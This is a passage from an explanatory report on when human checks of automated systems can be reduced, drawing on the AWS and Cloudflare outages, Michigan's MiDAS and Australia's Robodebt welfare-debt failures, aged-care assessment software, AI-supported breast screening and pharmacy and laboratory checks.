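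Cloudflare also found that an outage can lock out the engineers who have to fix it, because they use the company's own products to reach its systems. Only a handful had emergency access that avoided this problem. The company has set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in April 2026.

### Amazon: the service with no address

The fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, took effect immediately. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, computers could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia on which many other services depend. The Domain Name System, the internet's directory, still contained DynamoDB's name but no longer listed any machines under it.

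AWS updates this directory automatically, because a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of entries in each region, and machines constantly join, leave or fail. One program plans which machines to list. Three copies of a second program carry out the plans, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of these copies interfered with each other.

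One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it did not check again. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then replaced the new plan with its own old one. The other copy deleted that old plan as outdated, which removed every address for the service. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented all three copies from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

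AWS had installed several copies to make the system more reliable, but this fault could occur only with at least two copies. This supports Sagan's argument that an added part can create a new way to fail, although the extra copies may have prevented other outages.

Human approval of each plan would not have helped, because each plan was suitable when the program produced it. The outage resulted from the order in which two copies of the program applied and deleted the plans. A rule blocking any change that left a service with no addresses would have prevented it, even if nobody understood how the two copies interfered with each other. AWS switched off this automation worldwide and said it would add protections against incorrect plans before turning it back on.

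Engineers identified the directory as the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and from 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and restarted machines selectively.

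Later, an automatic health check began taking working equipment out of service. It was testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately passed and failed, and the check acted on these false alarms automatically. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled its ability to move traffic away from areas it had marked as failing, which ended the connection errors. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity such a check can remove.

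People had no useful part in approving the original changes, but they were essential in ending the outage. People can also cause outages. In February 2017 an AWS employee following an established procedure mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The tool carried out the mistyped command across many machines at once.

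A more recent cluster of failures is much weaker evidence about how faults spread, because failures that happen close together can be separate faults rather than one fault spreading. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had problems. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press).

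### Are some processes too fast for human approval?

Defenders of unattended automation argue that requiring approval would make some services impossible, and for individual actions they are plainly right. At five seconds each, approving Knight's 4 million trades would have taken one person more than seven months without a break. Delay can also be harmful, because investors benefit from faster trading and security companies have to act before attackers do.

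Even a person who reacts quickly and has an off switch cannot contain such a process very well. If Knight had disconnected its router after five minutes instead of 45, it would still have made about 440,000 unwanted trades, assuming a steady pace. At the same pace, an automatic limit that acted within a second would have allowed about 1,500.

But most of the fast faults began when somebody changed a file or a setting, often well before the damage started. The change caused a program to repeat an action thousands of times a second.

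| Case | Where someone could have looked | Time before the harm began |
|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | The reading on the stuck gauge | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Knight Capital | The code on the eight servers | Up to 5 days |
| CrowdStrike | The file before its release | As long as the company chose to wait |
| Cloudflare, November | The change to the database | As long as the company chose to wait |
| AWS, October | The design of the automation | No useful moment that night |

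Speed was therefore no reason to skip a review of Knight's installation, since the review would have taken little effort and probably been effective. At CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, human approval would have failed mainly because the reviewer would have had to recognise an assumption hidden in another program. Both companies could have waited for a reviewer. Trying a change on a few machines first can reveal a fault without anyone having to know what is wrong beforehand.

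A stronger version of the argument is that changes are becoming too frequent to review. Cloudflare recently ran the release process for one of its systems more than 50 times in a week. People could still review about seven changes a day, but not 288 files. The pressure to move quickly is also growing, because AI tools are finding more security weaknesses and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that this rush can itself cause glitches. Companies will probably have to reserve human review for a smaller share of their changes, and if they choose the wrong ones, the dangerous changes will go unreviewed.

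Faults that spread quickly are easier to detect, and one that stops millions of computers is hard to miss. Cloudflare's tests found its fault within three minutes, while the error in the QRISK2 heart calculator went unnoticed for about seven years. At Knight and Cloudflare, people noticed a problem quite early, then spent most of the time trying to identify it.

Staff may not need to know the cause of a fault before stopping the process, provided that stopping is safe. Knight could have disconnected its router and lost some business for the morning. At Buncefield, the supervisors could have asked for the pipeline to be shut down, although staff gave that pipeline priority because the depot might have to pay a penalty for slowing or stopping it. Cloudflare and AWS had a harder problem, because a complete shutdown would have been another outage for their customers. They needed a way to stop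 the faulty part, or return to an earlier version, while the rest of the network kept working.

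## What happened when welfare agencies let software decide alone?

Welfare agencies in Michigan and Australia sent very large numbers of letters wrongly accusing people of fraud after they took staff out of the process. Such errors are harder to notice than a computer outage because a wrong letter looks just like a correct one. Often only the recipient knows it is wrong, and the agency may not believe them. Michigan kept staff on some cases, which allows a rare comparison of decisions made with and without people.

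### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began processing unemployment claims with a system called MiDAS, which looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' information. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, by Kruth, quotes a claimants' advocate who called the results "robo-fraud" because the system could at the time issue a fraud finding with nobody involved. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so somebody accused of fraudulently taking $1,000 owed $5,000, plus interest.

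The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed the 62,784 findings from those 22 months that nobody had appealed (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that software had made alone. They reversed 44 percent of the other 22,589, in which the software had started the case and then referred it to an investigator.

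The number of fraud findings had also risen. Kruth reported more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, so a normal year had produced about 5,000 at most. Reviewers reversed about 70 percent of the findings across both groups, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). If the same share of the 2014 findings were wrong, about 18,000 were wrong that year. That would be more than three times as many as in a normal year, even if every finding in a normal year had been wrong. The review did not go back before October 2013, so it is unclear whether the share of wrong findings also rose.

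### Where the figure of 93 percent came from

Many accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93 percent. The figure comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review*, which found 20,965 of 22,427 findings made by software alone to be wrong. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 such findings in the final count, the reviewers reversed about 74 percent of the remaining 17,768, which brought the overall rate for software-only findings down to 85 percent. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a law professor's account of the affair, applies the 93 percent to more than 60,000 findings, including those that staff had handled. That is too high, since the final review reversed about 70 percent of that larger group.

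The agency's two groups of cases also changed size during the review. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that roughly 28,000 of about 50,000 cases had some staff involvement. By August, it counted 22,589 out of 62,784. It had evidently added cases and seems to have moved some between the groups, so the line between "software alone" and "with staff" was probably less clear than the final percentages suggest.

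### How much did the investigators help?

MiDAS did not send cases to investigators at random, so the gap between 85 and 44 percent could reflect either the effect of having a person check or differences between the cases themselves.

The review doesn't show how many false accusations the investigators stopped, because it covered only cases that ended in a penalty and excluded the accusations they threw out. If the referred cases were as bad as the rest, 85 of every 100 accusations were false. If the investigators let all 15 true ones through, a 44 percent reversal rate means that about 12 false ones got through as well. They would then have stopped 73 of the 85, or 86 percent, which is about the same rate as the pharmacists who checked tablets in Michigan. But if MiDAS referred stronger cases, of which only 44 percent were false, the investigators may have stopped none of the false accusations.

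Under either explanation, the human check protected claimants poorly. About 9,900 cases (some people had several) went through an investigator and still ended in a fraud finding that the agency later withdrew.

The reviewers could make mistakes too. They worked for the agency whose decisions they were judging, while a congressman and the state legislature were pressing it to fix the problem. A claimant could also still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at judging intent. A mismatch between two records can't reveal intent, whereas a person could at least have phoned the claimant to ask about it.

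### A rule that the staff applied too

By the May 2017 release, the reviewers had examined 14,454 of the investigators' cases and reversed 6,872. According to the release, 72 percent of these reversals happened because the agency had spread a worker's wages for a whole quarter evenly over the weeks.

If a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter, his employer will report $6,500 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who relies on the same average will make the same mistake as the software. The investigator's check is then not independent, and it can miss this kind of error every time.

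Without those roughly 4,950 cases, the reviewers would have reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500, or 20 percent. So one bad rule accounts for most of the investigators' errors. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator might have done in the first place.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. After that, the reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often slow to do. Some of the claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but the agency could not prove it.

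### Appeals as a late check

Claimants could appeal to a judge, but only within 30 days. The agency counted appeals in 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total. Even if all of them succeeded, they corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

Many people did not know they had anything to appeal. Kohl writes that the agency sent findings to out-of-date addresses, sometimes about claims dating back to 2007. David Vela, an electrician, found out when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week, two years after the notice had gone to the wrong address. A judge eventually cleared him.

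Appeals also came too late to stop the fault. When the pharmacy technician catches a wrong bag, someone checks the slot, but a judge who caught a false finding cancelled only that finding, and MiDAS kept running. George Patterson, a millwright who recorded his jobs and benefits in a ledger, spent $2,000 on a lawyer and defeated a demand for $18,000. He then received another fraud finding for the same period of unemployment.

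Michigan has since reduced the penalty from 400 to 100 percent and agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had falsely accused, in addition to $20.8 million in refunds. Kohl reports that some people who missed the deadline were still losing wages because of old findings years later. In November 2023 the US Department of Labor issued guidance that stops states from making such decisions without human review. That would have prevented the 40,195 findings made by software alone, but the investigators' record suggests it would not have prevented the averaging.

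### Robodebt

Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale, by averaging earnings over a whole year. Its welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while employers report yearly totals to the tax office. For years the Department of Human Services compared the two and selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. An officer then checked each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

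The Robodebt scheme replaced most of this work with software. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the process. People received a letter with instructions to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn and still receive the full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

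This would create a false debt for a woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The real rules were more complicated, but this example assumes that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

Average income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Benefit at that income: $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

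Supposed overpayment: ($500 − $50) × 13 = $5,850

The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it, the same calculation would have been right. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people who move on and off benefits often don't have a steady income.

After small trials, the department fully launched the online system in September 2016. It was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as it used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

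Much of this was predictable. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. Letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left the responsible team's phone number off them so that people would use the website. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

### Was the fault in the automation or in the rule?

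The commission found that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The old process supports that finding. Officers independently checked the computer's figure by collecting payslips and employers' records, which showed what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. They could also drop a case that made no sense, which the software could not do. The commission described the software's rules as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

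The officers' slowness had also protected people. The government wanted to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken the officers about 43 years. Since they could investigate so few, they chose the ones most likely to be real overpayments. This left hundreds of thousands of possible debts unexamined, but the commission thought the officers had probably already found most of the money. A discrepancy alone also did not show that anyone had been overpaid.

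However, the rule was unlawful whether staff or software applied it, because the law required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. In 2015 the Department of Human Services ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when the recipient did not reply. Staff told to apply an unlawful rule will produce unlawful debts, as Michigan's investigators also showed when they averaged wages.

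For the most part, the averaging rule made the debts wrong, while automation let the department raise so many of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Officers applying the same rule at their old pace could have raised about 80,000 debts in the scheme's four years, or a tenth as many. If the department had kept the software but required payslips to support each debt, there would have been far fewer false debts and probably very little of the promised saving. The government was counting on both averaging and doing without staff to achieve that saving.

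### Three years after the first complaints

Robodebt's fault was public by December 2016 and January 2017, when the press reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, including some who first heard of them from a debt collector. But the government kept using averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths began after the problem was public.

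Several official checks could have stopped it sooner. People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those people's cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. If it disagreed, it could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but it never did. Nobody published first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily find out about them.

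In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported technical problems with the scheme but accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the averaging was not permissible, but the department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised.

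When a recipient called Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. A second case, brought by a recipient called Amato, ended the averaging after the government's own senior lawyer had advised that averaging could not prove a debt.

The main problem in these years was that the people who caught the fault had no authority to stop the process. They included journalists, welfare groups, tribunal members, lawyers and many of the people who received the letters. Those who did have the authority were relying on the savings.

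### Settlements and reform

The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total it had to repay or write off at $1.751 billion. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation. Information Age reported that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men, and that the commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

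The commission accepted that some people whose debts were cancelled had been overpaid, but nobody knows how many, because the department had not collected the evidence. As in Michigan, the authorities withdrew more decisions than there were people who owed nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about automated decisions. First, people should have a clear way to seek a review, and departments should explain in plain language how the automation works and publish its rules so that outside experts can examine them. Second, the government should consider giving some body the power to audit such systems. Neither would require a person to approve each decision. Both focus on the system's design, where a reviewer can find a shared fault once rather than separately in each of 794,000 cases.

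The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Carney finds that most of the planned changes to the review system were in place by 2026, and that individuals again have an adequate way to get a wrong decision corrected. But departments could still keep secret how a new scheme works, and the reforms do much less about faults that affect everybody.

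Carney also points out that the courts ended Robodebt on a point of law. If the rule had been lawful but the arithmetic wrong, a court might have had no reason to intervene, and it's unclear who else would have stopped the scheme.

### Care assessments that the assessor cannot change

Australia now also lets software make decisions about care for older people. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rules-based algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Another algorithm decides how urgently the person needs help at home. Liao, writing for a guide to aged care, says that early official guidance promised assessors the power to override the result, but that the government removed that power before the system went live in November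 2025.

The Ombudsman has confirmed that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decision, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the health department had not complied with either of the commission's recommendations on automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports these findings, which came out on October 26.

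The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, told parliament in February that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and does not replace it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). That is true, but supplying the answers is not the same as checking the result. The algorithm can still put a frail person at too low a level when the assessor has entered every answer correctly.

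The department's better argument is that a standard method shares out the limited money for aged care more fairly. Two assessors might well judge the same person differently, and some might override the tool for anyone who pleaded with them. Overrides could therefore add errors as well as remove them.

No one knows how it would balance out, because there is no good measure of how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test the tool's accuracy. The department cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 completed assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions.

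Clinicians could test the tool directly by assessing a random sample of people without seeing its answer. At a hearing covered in The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, Senator David Pocock complained that no independent clinicians had verified the results this way. If two clinicians assessed each person, the test would also show how often clinicians disagree, and so how much less consistent the results would be if clinicians could override the tool.

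The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department is adding a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. They can correct a wrong answer but still cannot overrule the result. An assessor who is sure the result is wrong may be tempted to alter correct answers until it changes. The person being assessed might then get the right care, but the records would hide the algorithm's mistake.

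A bill to restore the override passed the Senate in 2026 and then stalled, according to Aged Care Insite. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for assessors to be able to override the algorithm. The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. The new route could help the people who use it, but it will help others only if someone looks for patterns in the successful cases and has the authority to change the algorithm.

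## When can a human check be removed without more errors getting through?

Researchers in southern Sweden tested a cut in human checking before making it routine, whereas Michigan and Australia learned what their welfare staff had been catching only after removing them from decisions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their breast scans read either by the usual two radiologists or under a system in which AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists. The AI system cut readings by 44 percent and found more cancers, without clearly missing more. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that removing human checks lets more errors through.

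### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the Swedish trial, known as MASAI, used software to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan. The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans got each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scans that scored 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists looked at after reading the scan without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The software failed to process 342 scans, which went back to the standard procedure, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025),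 in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

A cancer missed at screening may become apparent before the next appointment. The number of these interval cancers is the trial's best measure of errors that got through. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the two-year follow-up figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

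| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group. This 12 percent difference could easily be chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as an effect of the AI. The trial's margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, or from about 33 fewer women to 17 more in a group this size. The upper end is just below the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the AI system passed.

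The rise in the share of cancers found is also less impressive than it looks. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some women for a disease that would never have troubled them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which makes unnecessary treatment less likely for most of the extra cases.

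### Why losing the second reader did so little harm

The software sent the second radiologist to the scans where she was most useful. A meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite suggests that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, removing her from every scan in the AI group would have meant about 23 missed cancers. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening were in scans that scored 10, and in the AI group those scans still got two readers. If the extra cancers a second reader finds are distributed the same way, removing her from the other nine-tenths of scans meant only two or three missed cancers.

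That estimate may be too low, because the cancers that the software misses may be the ones that need a second human reader. In a later study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two human readers found some aggressive tumours that the software had scored low.

The check that the trial cut back was also fairly weak, because second readers in that part of Sweden normally see the first reader's verdict before giving their own and can be influenced by it. Cutting back second reading might let more errors through at a hospital where second readers work independently.

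The trial also gave radiologists in the AI group risk scores and marks to help them, which the other group did not have. MASAI therefore shows that one radiologist with this software can do about as well as two without it. It doesn't show that a hospital could drop a radiologist and put nothing in her place.

Above all, a radiologist still looked at every scan. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, said in the statement that ecancer published, "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". Keeping one radiologist also limits the harm a shared fault could cause. If a bad update had given every scan a low score, one radiologist would still have read each woman's scan, and the expected loss across the whole group would have been about 23 cancers. The loss would have been larger if the low scores had made the radiologists less careful.

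Those radiologists worked without AI in about half their sessions, because they rolled a die before each one to decide which group's scans to read. Their successors may not get that practice, and people who always have AI's help may lose some skill. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before and 22 percent afterwards, though the patients and the workload may have changed too.

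Other screening programmes have had similar results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Denmark, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women, with a third fewer readings and a fifth fewer recalls. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists.

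In their Stockholm study, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) also calculated that the AI would have found 246 cancers as the only reader, compared with 250 for two radiologists. This is the closest anyone has come to testing breast screening without a first human reader. But radiologists read every scan in the study, so no woman was cleared by software alone. The calculation also assumes that a panel of radiologists would still decide which of the flagged women to recall.

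### Blood tests that nobody looks at

Clinical laboratories have gone further than breast clinics. Technologists used to check each blood result before sending it to the doctor. Many laboratories now use autoverification, in which software releases results that pass a set of rules.

*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes 13 years of autoverification at one American hospital. The software held back a result if the instrument had reported an error, if something in the sample might interfere with the test, or if the value had changed implausibly since the patient's last one. It also checked for impossible combinations, such as more albumin than total protein (albumin is one of the proteins in blood). A bubble in the tube may cause that kind of error.

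The share of results released without a human check rose from 40 percent to 99.5 percent, so staff looked at 5,000 of every million results instead of 600,000.

The paper counts released results but not wrong ones, so it doesn't prove that errors stayed level. Still, removing the human check probably let few extra errors through. A technologist who sees a normal sodium level on a screen can compare it only with the patient's earlier results, and the software does that more reliably. Laboratories also check the machine independently by testing control samples whose correct values they already know. These tests can reveal a fault affecting many results that nobody would spot by reading patients' results one at a time.

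The rules catch strange results much better than slightly wrong ones. The English machines that read average blood sugar too high produced believable numbers, which would have passed a rule against absurd values and probably a technologist's review too.

### Technicians instead of pharmacists

Some American hospitals have kept the final check of filled orders but moved it from pharmacists to trained technicians, who are paid less. Each technician checks medicines that another technician has put together. A pharmacist still reviews the doctor's order.

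Ambrose and colleagues (2002) compared technicians and pharmacists at two hospitals in Los Angeles County. Technicians were right on 99.88 percent of the doses they checked and pharmacists on 99.52 percent, so technicians let through about a quarter as many errors. Adams, Martin and Stolpe (2011), in *"Tech-check-tech"*, reviewed 11 studies and found average accuracies of 99.6 percent for technicians and 99.3 percent for pharmacists.

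These percentages are higher than the 80 to 95 percent catch rates for pharmacists in tests with planted errors, but they are the share of all doses judged correctly, and most doses are right before anybody checks them. If 1 percent of doses are wrong, a checker who approves every dose will score 99 percent. One who catches 30 percent of the errors will score 99.3 percent, and one who catches 60 percent will score 99.6 percent. The studies are therefore good evidence that technicians do this job at least as well as pharmacists, but poor evidence that either group does it very well.

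A technician may do better because the job is narrower. She only compares a dose with an order, while a pharmacist doing the same check may be thinking about the next patient's kidney function. But she would also have less reason to question a dose of 38½ antibiotic tablets if it matched the order, so a hospital that gives this check to technicians depends more heavily on the pharmacist who reads the order.

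### When a person makes a good machine worse

In Swedish screening and American pharmacies, fewer or cheaper human checks did no measurable harm. Some experiments even suggest that adding a person can increase errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small but real difference. It did better than people alone, so the AI usually helped, but adding a person often made the results worse than the AI's alone.

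*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and people alone 55 percent. When people made the final decision with the AI's advice, they were right 69 percent of the time. In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. The people knew enough about birds to tell when the AI was wrong.

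Adding a person generally improved results where people were already better than the AI, and made them worse where the AI was better. MIT Sloan (2024) also reported more promise in creative tasks and losses in tasks that involved making a decision, which are much closer to checking.

A little algebra shows when a person with the final say reduces errors. Suppose the machine is wrong at a rate *e*. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but also changes a share *f* of its right answers into wrong ones. The error rate is then

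*e*(1−*c*) + (1−*e*)*f*

which is lower than *e* only if

*f* < *ec* ÷ (1−*e*)

The more accurate a machine is, the smaller the share of its right answers a human checker can spoil before the check adds more errors than it removes. If the machine is wrong 27 percent of the time and the checker corrects half of its mistakes, she can spoil up to 18 percent of its right answers. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times and she corrects 80 percent of its mistakes, she can spoil only about one right answer in 1,250.

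Overruling a correct result matters much less where the checker can only stop an item. When a technician rejects a correct bag of tablets, somebody packs it again and the patient gets it late. In the experiments, the person usually replaced the machine's answer with their own. Australia's aged-care assessors would do the same if they regained their override, so whether the override reduced errors would depend on how often they changed a correct result.

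The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. Wilson and colleagues point out that the pattern implies better models could make combinations of people and AI perform worse.

More recent work suggests that combining the judgements of several people and AI models could avoid this problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. A group can also outvote one person's bad judgement, whereas a lone reviewer with the final say can overrule a right answer. A hospital could hardly ask several doctors about every repeat prescription, but it might do so for the few cases where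 the software and the first doctor disagree.

### Barcodes, limits and automatic stops

A hospital that drops a human check usually relies on some machine check instead. In pharmacies, this is most often barcode matching.

Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006) inspected about 115,000 doses at one American hospital before its pharmacy introduced barcodes and about 254,000 afterwards. The pharmacy used the codes in three ways. In two of them, staff had to scan every dose, and the errors that barcodes are meant to prevent fell by 93 to 96 percent. In the third, which didn't require this, errors fell by 60 percent, but those that could have harmed a patient became 2.4 times as common. Even when staff scan every dose, barcodes can't catch a wrong order like the one at UCSF.

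A hard limit blocks an action and, unlike a warning, can't be dismissed. If UCSF's software had refused any dose above four Septra tablets, the boy could not have received 38½, but he could still have received three. Limits on volume work similarly. If renewal software that normally sends 200 prescriptions a day shut down at 400, the limit would contain a runaway program, but it would not stop software that sent the wrong dose 200 times a day.

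Limits can also apply to which jobs the machine does. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that Doctronic's renewal service leaves narcotics, stimulants and injections off its list of 191 drugs. Excluding these drugs makes the worst possible mistake less harmful, though it doesn't make the software more accurate.

A limit is useful only if it is tight enough. The MASAI researchers would have considered stopping their trial if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. The rate among women screened by two radiologists was about 5, so the AI group's rate would have had to be about 40 percent lower to reach the limit.

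Software can also hand a case to a person when it is likely to make a mistake. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this at Amazon Pharmacy, where technicians rewrite doctors' instructions in plain words for the label. A system called MEDIC picks out the dose, the frequency and other details, then suggests a sentence such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". It made no suggestion in roughly a fifth of cases, because the frequency was missing, it found two different doses, or the details conflicted with a database of medicines.

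The researchers compared MEDIC with a model that was trained on 1.5 million examples and always gave an answer. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the other model made about 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC. But in the cases where MEDIC did write directions, the other model made 42% fewer errors. MEDIC made fewer errors overall because it left the hard cases to technicians, and the comparison doesn't seem to include the technicians' own mistakes on those cases.

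When the pharmacy used MEDIC in its daily work, pharmacists caught 33 percent fewer errors before medicines went out. There were probably fewer errors to catch, but part of the drop could have come from pharmacists checking the tidier directions less closely. Counting caught errors isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The stops can miss a mistake when the instruction is complete and plausible. Pais and colleagues mention methotrexate, a drug that some patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily. "Take 20 mg by mouth once daily" has a verb, a dose and a frequency, so a rule that looks for missing parts would pass it. A separate part of MEDIC compares what the technician types with the doctor's instruction and could catch the mistake, unless the doctor had also written "daily".

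### Small first releases and random samples

Releasing CrowdStrike's file in stages would have spared most of the computers it crashed, but staged release works best on faults that are common and obvious. If a change harms one patient in 1,000, a first stage of 500 patients has only a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including anyone it harms, and somebody still has to notice the harm and connect it with the change. A slightly wrong heart-risk score could pass through every stage unnoticed.

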